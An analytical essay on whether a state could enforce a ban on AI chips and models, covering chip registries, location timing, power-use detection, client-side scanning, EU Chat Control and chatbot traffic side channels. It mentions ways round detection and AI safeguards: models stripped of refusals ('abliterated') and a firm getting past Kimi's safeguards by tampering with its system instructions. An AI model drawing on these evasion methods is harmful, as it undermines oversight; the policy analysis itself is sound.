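North Korean phones and tablets also record what their owners do. Researchers who analyzed a North Korean tablet in 2016 found that it would open only files that carried a government signature or that the user had created on that device. It also took screenshots at intervals, which the user could see but not delete. In 2025 the BBC examined a phone smuggled out of the country that saved a screenshot every five minutes in a folder its owner couldn't open.

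AI could make this monitoring much more effective, because the phones already take more screenshots than officers can check. If North Korea has 6.5 million such phones, each used for four hours a day, they would take about 312 million screenshots daily. Checking them all would require about 31,000 officers, each reviewing 10,000 a day. A model could process them for about $11 million a year at the price Patel assumed for camera footage. The phones would still have to send in the screenshots or analyze them on the device.

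It is hard to say how well North Korea's ban on foreign media works. South Korea's Ministry of Unification, which has interviewed thousands of defectors, reported in 2024 that about 83% of those who left between 2016 and 2020 had watched foreign videos. Defectors are a poor sample, since many lived near the Chinese border, where smuggled media are easy to get, and people who watch South Korean dramas may be more likely to leave. Still, most of them had watched foreign videos in a country where private citizens have almost no legal way to get online. They used memory cards and old media players that didn't check files for digital signatures. Defectors have also described bribing officers who caught them.

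Nearly all of this evidence predates the 2020 law. North Korea sealed its border that year because of Covid-19, and only 67 defectors reached the South in 2022, compared with more than 1,000 in 2019. The few who have left since say people still watch foreign media but are much more afraid. The harsher penalties and closer checks may have cut viewing sharply, but there is no good way to measure this.

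### How close these cases come to a ban on AI

None of the three governments used AI to read everything it collected. China's investigators compared lists of addresses with electricity accounts, which is ordinary database work. A system on the scale Patel imagines could have connected Ben's dams, friends and payments, and flagged a plant owner who gave the wrong answer on the phone. The failure to catch Ben in 2021 is therefore weak evidence about what the same state could do in 2030.

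How highly a state prioritizes a ban matters at least as much. Mining interfered with China's energy targets and capital controls, but it did not threaten the Communist Party's hold on power, and officials had other priorities for long periods. Iran's new terminal law, which allows imprisonment, did not exist until late 2025. North Korea comes closest to treating a ban as a matter of survival, but its enforcement before 2020 was loose enough that most defectors had seen foreign videos. A consolidator that believed an AI model outside its control could destroy it might try much harder for much longer.

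A ban on AI would be easier to enforce than a ban on mining in some respects and harder in others. China let its factories keep selling rigs, while a consolidator would probably control the sale of AI chips from the start. A miner also gets paid automatically for every hour a rig runs, while an owner of hidden AI chips has to find some use for them that is worth the risk. But a rig earns nothing unless it is in constant contact with a pool, whereas someone with a model on a private machine can run it offline and switch it off when an inspector is due.

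A consolidator would also keep AI chips for its own use, and official exemptions make a ban harder to police. Venezuela reaffirmed a total ban on cryptocurrency mining in May 2026, yet its estimated hashrate rose by about a fifth that quarter. An analyst quoted by Philpot attributes this to the state, which runs most of the country's mining and uses the ban against private miners who draw on the residential grid. Where legal and illegal machines look alike, a diverted chip can sit in a government data center, much as the mining rigs in Fuzhou sat in a supposed cloud computing company.

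North Korea's strictest controls would be the hardest to copy. Its citizens can buy only phones and tablets with state-approved software, so the state could build in its checks before anyone owned a device. A state trying to do the same elsewhere would start with billions of phones and computers that already run whatever their owners install.

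## Whether chips can be found through purchases, location and power use

AI chips are easier to control at the source than phones or files because few factories can make them. The Taiwanese company TSMC makes almost all of the world's advanced processors. Three companies make the fast memory that AI chips need, and only the Dutch firm ASML makes the machines that print the finest circuits. After a chip leaves the factory, a state can look for it in sales and shipping records, query it over the internet, or look for the electricity it uses.

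In *How to Catch a GPU*, Koopmanschap and Barten (2026) examined how far such methods would go in enforcing an international agreement on AI. (Most AI chips are GPUs, or graphics processing units.) They split the task into monitoring the chips that inspectors know about, keeping new chips from escaping that monitoring, and finding existing undeclared chips. They expect the search for undeclared chips to fail first as the amount of hardware worth hiding shrinks. Their analysis leaves out consumer graphics cards, which would be the hardest part of a broad possession ban to enforce.

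### Purchases and shipments

Many organizations hold records of chip sales. Nvidia knows which server makers and distributors bought its chips, and those firms know their own customers. Customs agencies have the shipping declarations, and banks have the payment records. A chip registry would combine these records into one list of every chip's serial number, owner and address.

Koopmanschap and Barten think the industry is concentrated enough for a registry of new chips to work. Inspectors could follow each chip from the factory to the building where it will run, and halt production at any factory they could not track. Since every chip would have its own entry, the registry would cover an order for sixteen chips as well as an order for 10,000, although a small shipment would be easier to steal in transit. The paper considers only technical feasibility, but a consolidator that did not control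 Taiwan or South Korea would also need their governments to cooperate.

Chips sold before the registry began are a bigger problem. The research organization Epoch AI has used public sources to trace 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million leading AI chips to the companies that own them. Koopmanschap and Barten expect further work to trace much of the rest, leaving on the order of a million chips unaccounted for. If each server room held 16 chips, the limit in the MIRI draft, a million chips would fill 62,500 rooms.

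Even when a chip's owner is known, its location may not be. Epoch AI has traced only 15% of the chips to specific buildings, though it looked only for large sites and could not demand documents. A government could order known owners to declare where their chips are and send inspectors to count them, but this would miss the chips whose owners it could not identify. The number of those chips would fall slowly as old hardware fails, but a chip kept switched off hardly wears out.

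AI would help most by connecting records of purchases, location and power use. Smugglers usually buy chips through a company set up to hide the real customer. Analysts can check whether such a company has staff, premises and enough electricity to run what it ordered, but this takes time, so they do it only for suspicious cases. AI software could check every buyer, and check again whenever the chips changed hands.

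### What smuggling shows about tracking today

American authorities have tracked chips for several years to enforce export controls, with poor results so far. Epoch AI estimates that about two million advanced chips entered China in 2024 and 2025 through schemes that hid their destination, according to Fernholz's *Export-banned Nvidia chips are behind China's most powerful AI models*. That is equal to about a tenth of the 20.2 million chips in Epoch's ownership data. Any count of smuggled goods is uncertain, and Nvidia disputes the scale of the problem. Infobae's *Nvidia dijo en privado a un congresista que sí puede rastrear sus* (2026) reports that in October the company called the known diversion insignificant.

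Investigators do discover some large shipments. The news report *Bill that would mandate AI chip location tracking gains industry support* mentions a March 2026 case in which federal prosecutors accused three people of plotting to send AI chips worth $2.5 billion on to China. At the MIRI draft's H100 price, that would be about 80,000 chips. The case shows that investigators can trace a big order through its paperwork, but also how much hardware people were willing to try to get past existing controls.

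The investigation of Megaspeed, a Singapore-based company suspected of diverting Nvidia chips to China, went slowly even after officials had a suspect. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that Commerce Department agents spent months on the case before it passed to the Justice Department in late 2025. Commerce put the company on its Entity List only in November 2026. Better analysis of sales records might have raised the suspicion sooner but would not have shortened the year that followed.

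Chips can also leave traces in the models people train on them. Will DePue, a former OpenAI researcher, analyzed the published weights of several Chinese models and found signs that developers had trained Moonshot's Kimi K3 and DeepSeek's V4 on Nvidia's Blackwell chips. The United States does not allow China to buy these chips, but Fernholz points out that the developers could have rented them in another country, so the finding doesn't prove smuggling. Epoch AI estimates that Malaysia alone imported 275,000 Nvidia AI chips in those two years. The method also works only if the developer publishes the weights, which somebody hiding a cluster would have no reason to do.

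In May 2026 the Senate passed the Stop Stealing our Chips Act, which would reward people who report illegal exports (Senator Warner's office, *Warner, Rounds Legislation to Prevent Smuggling of American Semiconductors into China*, 2026). Rewarding informants suits smuggling, because drivers, clerks and warehouse staff all handle the goods. It would be less effective against an owner who bought a few servers legally years ago and never declared them.

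All these cases involve data center chips. Shops also sell tens of millions of graphics cards a year, mostly to people who want to play games. A retailer may keep a record of the first sale, but owners then resell cards privately for cash or throw them out with old computers. Buying one card is normal for someone who plays games, so AI analysis can't learn much from a record of the purchase.

### Timing a chip's reply

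Location verification could show whether a chip has moved since its sale. A trusted server at a known place sends the chip a random number. The chip signs the number with a private key, a secret code stored in its hardware, and sends the signature back. The signature identifies the chip, and the reply's delay gives the chip's maximum possible distance from the server.

If the reply arrives after t seconds and signals travel at v kilometres per second, the distance d satisfies

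d ≤ vt ÷ 2

because the message has to go there and back. Light in an optical fibre covers about 200,000 kilometres a second, so every millisecond of delay allows the chip to be at most 100 kilometres away. (With radio links, which are faster, the limit is about 150.) Cables rarely run straight and the chip needs time to sign, so its real distance is usually much shorter than the limit.

Suppose a company says its chips are in southern Malaysia, and a server in Singapore gets a reply from one of them after 5 milliseconds. The chip is then at most 750 kilometres away, even by the more generous limit. Shanghai is about 3,800 kilometres from Singapore, so a reply from there would take at least 25 milliseconds. With servers in several cities, the verifier can draw a circle around each one and narrow the chip's location to the area where the circles overlap.

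A dishonest owner can delay a reply, which makes the chip look farther away, but can't make the reply arrive early. A slow reply therefore proves little. The chip may have moved or the network may have been busy, so the verifier has to repeat the test and use the fastest reply.

In *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, Scher and Thiergart (2024) regard the chip's private key as the main weakness of on-chip location checks. Anyone who extracted it could answer the check from another machine at the expected location. They expect these checks to need either new chips with better protection against tampering or a second processor fitted beside an existing chip. Inspectors could instead visit data centers, count the chips and install cameras, which needs no new technology but requires access to every building.

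The timing test has two further limits for enforcing a possession ban. First, it locates a chip only to within tens or hundreds of kilometres. That is enough to distinguish Malaysia from China, which is what export controls require, but a chip that someone moves from a data center to a basement in the next town would still pass. Second, the chip must be able to respond. If the owner disconnects it from the internet, the verifier learns only that it has stopped responding, and still has to find out whether it is broken, in storage or in use.

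### Which chips could answer

Nvidia's Fleet Intelligence, introduced in 2025, uses data from servers and the delay in their communications to estimate where chips are, according to EconoTimes' *Nvidia Requires Emerging Overseas Cloud Providers to Track GPU Locations* (2026). TecnoAndroid's *Nvidia Fleet Intelligence obbligatorio per i neocloud esteri* (2026) says the customer installs the program on the server, and it sends data to a cloud service run by Nvidia. It supports the Hopper generation, which includes the H100, and the newer Blackwell and Vera Rubin chips. Only the two newer generations can also prove cryptographically that the hardware is genuine and its configuration is unaltered.

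Nvidia announced on November 30 that it would require neoclouds (cloud companies that specialize in renting out AI chips) outside the United States to use its Fleet Intelligence tool, according to Martin (2026), *Nvidia To Use Fleet Intelligence Tool To Combat GPU Smuggling*. The tool covered a little over 100,000 chips at the time, about 0.5% of the 20.2 million in Epoch AI's data. Nvidia also plans to inspect sites after delivery, but TechRadar's *Buying Nvidia GPUs overseas now comes with new strict guidelines attached* notes that the company has not disclosed any penalties for customers who refuse.

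A requirement like this can keep cooperative companies honest, and a neocloud that wants to buy Nvidia's next chip has a strong reason to cooperate. But a private owner who has no further business with Nvidia can leave the program off. So the tool can't find a hidden chip by itself, but it could help narrow the search by accounting for the chips that aren't hidden.

A US bill introduced in May 2025, the Chip Security Act, would go further by requiring advanced chips to have a way to verify their location before they can be exported. A House committee approved it by 42 votes to 0 in March 2026, according to The Lobby News' *Chip Security Act*. That month the Semiconductor Industry Association, to which Nvidia belongs, called the requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". According to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry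 Group's Doubts* (2026), Representative Bill Foster, a cosponsor, later said that Nvidia's representatives had told him privately that the company could do it. Foster said they never put this in writing, and Nvidia has not confirmed it.

Eastland reports in *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia, chip sales* that the last congressional leader whose approval the bill needed agreed in early December to include it in the annual defence act, which Congress had not yet passed. The bill would direct the Commerce Department to require either location tracking or inventory monitoring for advanced chips sent abroad. As drafted, it would also accept inspections or statements from the companies themselves. Infobae cites a September finding by the Center for Security and Emerging Technology, a research group at Georgetown University, that timed signals are the cheapest of these options.

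The bill concerns exports, so it would not help the United States find chips inside its own borders, and it would not disable a chip found in the wrong place. Foster plans to propose a stricter law next year requiring advanced chips to check for a valid licence before going online. A consolidator might prefer a version in which chips would not run at all without a current licence. Instead of the state having to find a hidden chip, its owner would have to keep obtaining permission to use it. But this would apply only to chips built that way, and the millions already in use would keep running.

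AI adds less to location checks than to any other kind of search for chips, because the calculation is simple. The test verifies the chip's signature on a reply and halves the round-trip time to work out how far away the chip could be. AI software might detect odd changes in a site's delays, but a simple rule could do much of that.

### The electricity a cluster uses

An H100 draws 700 watts, and its share of the rest of the server draws several hundred more. Estimates of the total differ. Koopmanschap and Barten allow about 1 kilowatt per chip, while Teague, Rajmohan and Muehlhaeuser (2026), in *Could Underwater Data Centers Pose a Risk to AI Treaty Verification?*, put 100,000 H100s at 70 megawatts for the chips alone and about 150 with servers and network switches. Nvidia rates its own eight-chip H100 server at up to 10.2 kilowatts. The table uses that rating, or 1.3 kilowatts per chip,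 and an average American household use of 10,500 kilowatt-hours a year:

| Hardware | Power at full load | Average US homes that use as much |
|---|---|---|
| 100,000 H100s | 130 megawatts | about 100,000 |
| 10,000 H100s | 13 megawatts | about 10,000 |
| 100 H100s | 130 kilowatts | about 100 |
| 16 H100s | 20 kilowatts | 17 |
| One top consumer card | 0.6 kilowatts | half of one |

Power companies hold the data on electricity use, usually as a reading from each customer's smart meter every 15 to 60 minutes. An analyst would look for a high load that hardly changes between day and night, because a cluster training a model runs around the clock, while offices and shops use much less power at night.

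A government looking for data centers above 10 megawatts would have few places to check. Koopmanschap and Barten use a 2023 estimate, made with 70% confidence, that the world had between 335 and 1,325 of them. Aluminium smelters, paper mills and bitcoin mines also draw a lot of power day and night, so power use alone doesn't identify an AI cluster. But a government could visit all of these sites in its territory within a few months.

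Satellites can help find clusters of this size by their cooling equipment. A 10-megawatt cluster fits into a building of about 2,000 square metres but needs a row of cooling towers that would normally serve a much larger building. An image classifier built by Joshua Clymer recognized every data center above 10 megawatts in its test sample and missed all four below that size. Four is a very small sample, and Koopmanschap and Barten warn that their estimate of the detectable size depends on this one study. Intelligence agencies may be able to do better than this classifier.

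Both signals weaken quickly as sites get smaller. At 1 megawatt, or about 1,000 H100s by Koopmanschap and Barten's figures, a cluster can use the same kind of cooling equipment as a hospital or supermarket. At 100 kilowatts, it fits into a 12-metre shipping container with ordinary air-conditioning units. The 2023 estimate puts the number of data centers above 100 kilowatts at 10,000 to 30,000 worldwide, not counting other businesses with refrigerators, telephone equipment or night shifts. In the United States alone, such a load could be hidden among millions of mid-size commercial customers. Koopmanschap and Barten conclude that a 100-kilowatt cluster has no distinctive power signature, and sixteen H100s would use only a fifth as much power.

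A cluster that serves customers may also use power less steadily than one that trains a model, because fewer people ask it questions at night. Its power use would then look more like an ordinary office's. A site that generates its own electricity would not appear in the power company's records.

### What cannabis growers' bills revealed

Police have used electricity records for decades to look for people growing cannabis under lamps. In 2006 British Columbia passed a law that let towns get the addresses of homes using more than 93 kilowatt-hours a day, roughly three times the normal amount. In California, Sacramento's public power company gave the police lists of heavy users for about ten years. It sent more than 33,000 tips, according to the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a civil-liberties group that supported a lawsuit against the practice. The threshold for being listed reportedly fell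 in that time from 7,000 kilowatt-hours a month to 2,800, about the same as British Columbia's.

Sixteen H100s running continuously would use about 490 kilowatt-hours a day, five times the British Columbia limit, so they would stand out at once in a private house. A top consumer card running day and night would use about 14 kilowatt-hours a day, well below the limit. A kettle, while it is on, draws two to five times as much power as the card. Most owners would also run the card for only a few hours a day, as gamers do.

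Cannabis growing is also easier to recognize from electricity use than computing is. Growers commonly keep the lamps on for exactly twelve hours a day to make the plants flower, so their power use rises sharply once a day and falls sharply twelve hours later. A trained model could pick out that pattern among millions of meter readings. A server has no such daily pattern, and its readings may be impossible to distinguish from those of a row of freezers.

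It is hard to say how often the 33,000 tips were right, because they were suspicions, not confirmed finds of plants. Growers also adapted, often by taking power from the line before it reached the meter. British Columbia's power company responded by comparing the electricity that entered a neighbourhood with the total billed to customers there. This can show that power is missing from a street, but not which house is taking it.

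These signals can lead police to hidden computing hardware, but they reveal little about what the power is used for. In 2021, police in Sandwell, a borough in the English West Midlands, noticed heavy wiring, ventilation ducts and a lot of heat at an industrial unit and raided it, expecting to find cannabis. Instead, they found about 100 computers mining bitcoin on stolen electricity.

AI would be most useful here for combining meter data with other records. Jiangsu's investigators found mining addresses that used only 2.4 kilowatts on average, but they could also look for connections to mining pools. A steady 20-kilowatt load is weak evidence of AI chips by itself, but it is stronger evidence at an office whose tenant has two employees, no cold store and an old invoice for two AI servers.

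### Two layered schemes

Because every signal can fail, researchers have proposed using several at once. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) describes six layers. One uses security features inside the chips. Two use separate devices that either intercept the data passing between chips or measure physical quantities such as power. The other three rely on whistleblower programmes, interviews with staff, and intelligence agencies. The scheme uses satellite images only as a supplement.

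The scheme's strength comes from its layers, which should be largely independent. If each of six independent layers had a hypothetical 50% chance of exposing a violation, the chance that all six would miss it would be under 2%. But Baker and colleagues limit their scheme to the use of thousands of chips for several months, and it would weaken quickly below that scale. A cluster of sixteen chips has perhaps one person who knows about it, no staff to interview and little traffic for an intelligence agency to notice. If each layer had only a 5% chance of exposing the violation, all six would miss it about three times in four.

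Scher and Thiergart put more weight on tracking chips from the factory than on looking for secret data centers, because hidden sites may be hard to detect, the supply chain is narrow, and new training methods let many small sites work together as one large one. Because of these training methods, they conclude that inspectors may need to monitor even relatively small data centers. If a large training run can be split among sites of 5,000 chips, a rule that exempts those sites would miss it.

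Despite their differences, both schemes would have owners declare their chips and inspectors check the declarations, and both would use informants to look for chips the owners left out. Baker and colleagues expect that owners could get around the chip-based and device-based layers until research makes them more secure, while the layers that depend on people could start with little preparation. Scher and Thiergart likewise say most of the methods in their report need years of development, though inspectors with full access to a building can often make up for missing technology.

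Both papers describe schemes for rival governments, such as the United States and China, each of which would have to let foreign inspectors in. A consolidator enforcing a ban against its own citizens would not need anyone's consent to enter a data center. But it would be looking for thousands or millions of small owners, which neither scheme was designed to do.

### From a data center to a desktop

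Hiding 10,000 chips from a determined state would be difficult even if nobody had registered them. Teague and colleagues recount that when Meta trained its Llama 3 model on 16,384 H100s, training stopped unexpectedly 419 times in 54 days, about once every three hours. Many common faults require a technician to clean or reconnect a cable by hand, so everyone maintaining a hidden cluster would have to keep it secret. Koopmanschap and Barten still don't rule out a hidden site of 10,000 to 100,000 chips, particularly if a government is hiding it. Within the consolidator's own territory, however, inspectors and electricity bills would probably be enough to find an ordinary company's cluster, with or without AI.

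Whether the state can find a server room of 16 to 100 chips depends mostly on whether the owner bought them before or after registration began. If the chips are in a registry, officials can ask to see them, and an owner who claims to have sold or scrapped them must produce a buyer or the remains. If they aren't, the state has to find the room among millions of businesses, using power data that fits many of them equally well. AI could help most with this search, because no office could compare every firm's invoices, premises and electricity use by hand. It would produce a list of places worth visiting, and an inspector would have to go to each one.

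These three methods can't find someone's individual graphics card. Its owner is one of millions of people who bought one legally, the card can't report its location, and it uses less power than a hairdryer. If a state ordered everyone to hand in their cards, as Australia did with semi-automatic rifles, it would have no practical way to tell from outside which houses still had one. To learn whether somebody was running a banned model on such a card, the state would have to monitor the computer or its internet connection.

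## Whether model files and their use can be found by monitoring networks and devices

A state can detect a banned model when someone downloads, stores or runs it. A download crosses someone else's network, so the state can monitor it without access to the holder's machine. A stored file or a model run offline stays on that machine, so the state has to get software onto it to find the model.

### Downloading a model

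Most websites encrypt their traffic, so an internet provider can't read a file as it passes. The provider can still see which customer is connected, usually which site they are using, and when and how much data moves. Encryption hardly changes the amount. McDonald and Bar Or (2025), in *Whisper Leak*, give the relation as

size of encrypted data = size of original data + C

where C is a small constant. A provider can therefore work out the size of a downloaded file quite closely.

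A model's file size is roughly its number of parameters times the storage each one takes. The table assumes a connection of 100 megabits per second and 7 gigabytes (GB) for an hour of high-resolution (4K) video:

| Model | Parameters | Approximate file size | Download time | Hours of 4K video with as much data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-oss-20B | 21 billion | 14 GB | 19 minutes | 2 |
| gpt-oss-120B | 117 billion | 65 GB | 1.4 hours | 9 |
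| DeepSeek-R1 | 671 billion | 690 GB | 15 hours | 99 |
| Kimi K2 | 1 trillion | 1,000 GB | 22 hours | 143 |

The smallest of these looks like a film or a game update. The largest exceeds the roughly 700 GB that an average American broadband household uses in a month, so an internet provider could notice it without AI.

The size of a download is much more informative when its source is also known. Hugging Face lists the exact size of each file, so a provider that saw 65 GB arrive from Hugging Face's servers could look up which models are that size. This would often work for altered copies too, because further training changes the numbers in a model but not how many there are, although compressing a model changes its size.

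Small models are also becoming more capable. Stanford's 2025 AI Index found that the smallest model to score above 60% on a common knowledge test had 540 billion parameters in 2022 and 3.8 billion in 2024. At two bytes per parameter, that is a drop in file size from about 1,080 GB to under 8 GB. Enforcing a ban on models above a fixed level of ability would therefore require detecting smaller and smaller downloads.

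### What hosting sites know

A hosting site's logs can record which file it sent, when, and to which internet address or user account, and internet providers can usually match an address to a customer. A state that obtained the logs would have a long list of people who had downloaded a model before it was banned.

The list of downloaders would have gaps and many irrelevant entries. The billion-plus downloads of Alibaba's Qwen models include repeat downloads by servers that fetch the same file each time they restart, so far fewer people have downloaded them. A university may have thousands of users behind a few addresses. Logs also go back only as far as the company has kept them. Like the register of radio owners in the occupied Netherlands, they show who once had the item but not whether they still have it.

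After a ban, open hosting would presumably stop, and people would get models from foreign sites or from each other. Investigators can join public file-sharing networks, where any user can see the IP addresses of others sharing a file. The American record industry used this method from 2003 to 2008 to sue or threaten about 35,000 people, but file-sharing remained common throughout.

Matthew Eitel, in an article for CEPA, a Washington think tank, compares export controls on AI models with earlier American controls on encryption software. The Clinton administration loosened those controls in 1996, when there was little evidence that they were achieving their goals. The comparison is imperfect, since no government in the 1990s could inspect internet traffic as thoroughly as China does now.

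The state has the advantage over anyone who downloads a model from a known site after the ban begins. AI adds little here, because comparing addresses and file sizes is ordinary database work. It would help more with investigating the resulting leads, for example by searching a household's messages for signs of which member wanted the model.

Someone needs to download a banned model only once without being caught, so the state would have to monitor networks constantly. If 100,000 people tried to download the model in a year and the state detected 95% of them, 5,000 would still get a copy undetected. They could give it to friends on a portable drive, and the copying would leave no trace on any network. Everyone who downloaded the model before the ban would already have a copy.

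### Looking for the file on a device

Client-side scanning means putting software on people's own devices to check their files or messages. Abelson, Anderson and colleagues (2021), in *Bugs in our Pockets*, set out the first full case against it. They were 14 computer security researchers, including several inventors of modern cryptography, and they wrote soon after Apple announced a plan to check iPhone photos for known images of child sexual abuse. (Apple dropped the plan in December 2022.)

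In the systems they describe, an organization that curates banned material turns each item into a hash, a short string of characters that serves as a fingerprint. Device makers include the list of hashes in their normal software updates. The scanner computes hashes for the user's files and compares them with the list. A match goes to a server for a second automated check, then perhaps to a human reviewer, and finally to the police.

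Scanning for hashes would work very well on unaltered model files. A home computer can compute an ordinary cryptographic hash of a 14 GB file in less than a minute, and two different files almost never have the same hash. If a scanner found a file whose hash matched that of gpt-oss-20B, the file would almost certainly be gpt-oss-20B.

Exact matching misses altered copies, because changing a single number in the file gives a completely different hash. Users often alter model files for reasons unrelated to evasion, such as training a model further on their own documents, compressing it to fit a smaller graphics card or converting it for another program. CBS News' *Open-weight AI models are more vulnerable to manipulation and can lack oversight* notes that Hugging Face lists more than 8,000 models under "abliterated", a term for copies that no longer refuse requests. A curator could add the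 hash of every published variant, but not the hashes of unpublished ones.

### Matching altered copies and recognizing new ones

Companies recognize slightly altered copies of pictures by using perceptual hashes, which stay nearly the same when somebody resizes an image or saves it in another format. Something similar should be possible for models, because light retraining changes most of a model's weights only slightly, and a scanner could compare a sample of them with the original's.

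Such matching works on people who aren't trying to avoid it. Abelson and colleagues cite an experiment by Jain and two co-authors, who found barely visible changes that hid 99.9% of the images they tested from perceptual hashing. Loosening the match to catch the altered images would have flagged too many innocent ones for anyone to review. The figure may not apply to models, since an altered model has to stay useful rather than look the same. But the basic problem does apply, because the scanner has to recognize an altered file without knowing how it was changed.

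The alternative is a classifier, a program trained on examples to judge whether a file it has never seen is of the banned kind. The evidence from abuse material is discouraging. Știrile ProTV's *Parlamentul European a prelungit Chat Control până în 2028* reports that several analyses, including a study for the European Parliament, found that software recognizes known abuse images accurately but can't yet detect unknown ones reliably.

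Recognizing an unknown model file should be much easier than judging an unknown photograph. Standard programs can load a model only if it has a standard layout, which a scanner can look for. Deciding whether the model is illegal is harder. Phones and computers already contain lawful models that transcribe speech, translate signs or sort photos, so the scanner would have to measure what an unfamiliar one can do. A simple size limit would find a 690 GB model on a home computer, but would be less reliable for an 8 GB one.

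Putting the scanner on the user's device also helps people who want to defeat it. They can take it apart and test files against it in private, whereas they can see only the results from a scanner on a company's server. When Apple's matching algorithm turned up in an existing version of the iPhone software, outsiders took about two weeks to reverse engineer it, and then began producing harmless images that triggered a match.

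The state can use AI to compare models and to retrain its classifier as new variants appear, while people holding banned models can use it to write software and to check whether a changed file still sets off the scanner. The holders gain more from AI as long as they control their own machines, because they can keep trying in private until something works. They can also encrypt the file, which hides its layout and contents from any scanner until they open it again.

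### Who would have to install the scanner

A state can change that balance by controlling the device, which requires help from the companies that make it. Abelson and colleagues consider three places for a scanner. Users can escape a scanner in a single app by switching to another app. Apple's design ran as a separate layer that checked photos only when they were about to be uploaded to its online storage, so users could avoid it by turning off the backup. A scanner in the operating system, the software that runs the whole device, can access everything on the device.

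To enforce a ban on possessing models, a state would have to monitor devices through the operating system, because a model file never has to pass through a messaging app or an online backup. Microsoft, Apple and Google make the operating systems on most computers and phones, so these three companies could add the monitoring to billions of devices in one round of updates.

These companies have strongly resisted government surveillance code, from Microsoft in the 1990s to Apple in 2016. One of their reasons is that a scanner with full access could also copy files, record passwords and turn on the microphone, and anyone who broke into it, including foreign spies, could do the same. That risk would also worry a consolidator. Nobody can check such code with confidence. Abelson and colleagues retell how James Gosler, of the American weapons laboratory Sandia, hid traps in a program of fewer than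 3,000 lines, and an elite team at the National Security Agency failed to find them.

In an early example of device monitoring, China ordered in 2009 that all new personal computers come with a program called Green Dam. The authorities presented it as a pornography filter, but it also looked for phrases such as "Falun Gong", the name of a banned spiritual movement, and reported them. A bug let any website a user visited take control of the computer. After protests at home and abroad, the government made the program optional for home users that summer.

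The largest gap is Linux, a free operating system that most AI servers use. Anyone can change its code to remove a scanner, and no single company can stop them. To close the gap, the state would need computer makers to build machines that start only with approved software, as North Korea's phones and most game consoles do. It would then have to wait years for the new machines to replace existing ones.

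Chip makers could help with new hardware, but their ability to detect banned models would be limited. Nvidia could add a check to the driver, the program through which a computer controls its graphics card. However, the driver handles long series of multiplications, and those of a banned model look much like those of a lawful one. The driver could more easily refuse to run any model without a valid licence, much like the proposed licence checks for chips, but owners could keep an older driver.

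### The European proposal

The European Union has argued since 2022 about whether to require scanning of private messages for child sexual abuse material. The European Commission proposed letting authorities order messaging services to scan users' messages, even those protected by end-to-end encryption, which lets only the sender and recipient read them. This part of the plan failed, according to Mondaq's *Chat Control*. The European Parliament excluded encrypted messages from its version in 2023, and in October 2025 the Danish presidency of the Council, where member states negotiate, proposed dropping compulsory scanning orders altogether.

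Companies may still scan unencrypted messages voluntarily under a law adopted in July 2026 that runs until April 2028. It replaced a temporary law that expired on April 3, 2026, after Parliament refused by 307 votes to 306 to extend it. The new law excludes end-to-end encrypted messages and so rules out client-side scanning, which the old law permitted, according to Bluewin's *EU Reaches Consensus on "Chat Monitoring"*.

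The permanent law remains unsettled. *EU-Staaten und Parlament weiter uneins* (Rudl, 2026) reported that a sixth round of talks ended in September without agreement on private chats. *Encryption and the scope of voluntary scanning* (2026) reported that in late November encrypted content was still provisionally excluded from the law, and that the main dispute was how far voluntary scanning could go. At least nine governments wanted it to cover unknown images and attempts by adults to groom children, while Parliament wanted to limit it to specific suspects.

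A draft from the Irish presidency, leaked on December 1, would remove the explicit protection of encrypted messages (Reuter (2026), *Zivilgesellschaft warnt vor Ausweitung der Überwachung*). The German lawyers' association warned that this could allow client-side scanning after all. The negotiators were aiming to finish on December 8.

More than 600 scientists signed an open letter against the plan that week. They argued that nobody can yet build a detector of unknown material or grooming "with error rates below a few percent", according to TechRadar's *Chat Control*. They also called matching of known images "considerably less precise and secure than originally claimed", according to The Brussels Times' *Nearly 600 researchers urge EU to reject 'Chat Control' proposal*. The chief technology officer of the Internet Watch Foundation, a British charity that compiles hashes of abuse images,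 has dismissed such objections as misconceptions. The charity regards matching as effective and already widely used.

For a ban on models, the scope of the law matters more than this dispute. Even the broadest European version covers only what people send each other, so it would miss a file that stays on a drive. A consolidator would have to go further than the EU has managed in more than four years, to ban something that far fewer people condemn than child abuse. But if client-side scanning became standard for messages, it would be easier to extend it to enforce a possession ban. Abelson and colleagues stress that once a scanner is on the device, only a policy decision keeps it from searching for other material or in other places.

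### Running a model on somebody else's computers

A company that hosts a model on its servers can read what users ask it. CBS News reports that Anthropic found people using its Claude models in ways that could help develop biological weapons, then banned the accounts and reported them. A state that licensed every host could require them all to do the same.

Outsiders can also learn something about a chatbot conversation without the company's help. A chatbot usually sends its answer in small encrypted pieces as it produces them, and the sizes and timing of the pieces form a pattern. McDonald and Bar Or, of Microsoft, tested whether this pattern reveals what a user is asking about. They asked 28 hosted models 100 versions of a question about the legality of money laundering, repeating each version 100 times, and mixed in 11,716 unrelated questions. They trained software to pick out the money-laundering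 conversations from the sizes and timing alone.

The software scored above 98% for 17 of the 28 models on a measure that combines how many target conversations it found and how many of its alerts were right. It scored roughly 71% to 84% for Google's and Amazon's models. McDonald and Bar Or projected that, if only one conversation in 10,000 concerned the topic, an observer would find 5% to 20% of those conversations for 17 models without a single false alarm.

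The projection is less certain than the main result. If the software finds a tenth of the target conversations, one false alarm per 100,000 unrelated conversations would make half its alerts wrong, and a sample of 11,716 questions is too small to measure such a low rate. The underlying leak still seems real. *NetEcho* (2025) also found that packet sizes and timing help an observer infer the content of an answer, even when the provider sends words in groups to make this harder.

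An enforcer would only need to know whether a connection leads to an unlicensed model. McDonald and Bar Or didn't test this directly, because they compared AI conversations with one another and not with video calls or web browsing. But if traffic patterns can distinguish two topics of conversation, they can probably also help to distinguish a chatbot from other services. That would make it risky to offer a banned model to many customers, because every answer would cross networks that the state can watch.

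AI gives the state its clearest gain here, because the software that reads these patterns is itself a form of AI. It improved as the two Microsoft researchers gave it more examples, and a state could collect far more examples than they did. Hosts can respond by adding random data to their answers, sending words in groups or sending dummy packets. In the study, each of these defences weakened the attack but none stopped it, and they make the service slower or more expensive to run.

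### Running a model offline

A model on the holder's own machine needs no connection and generates no network traffic, so better traffic analysis wouldn't detect it. The developer doesn't learn how it is used either. Mindgard, an AI security company, took about a week to get past the safeguards of Moonshot's Kimi 2.6 by interfering with its system instructions, the standing text that governs how it answers. Mindgard told Moonshot, but CBS News points out that the same thing could happen without the developer knowing, because the model is open-weight.

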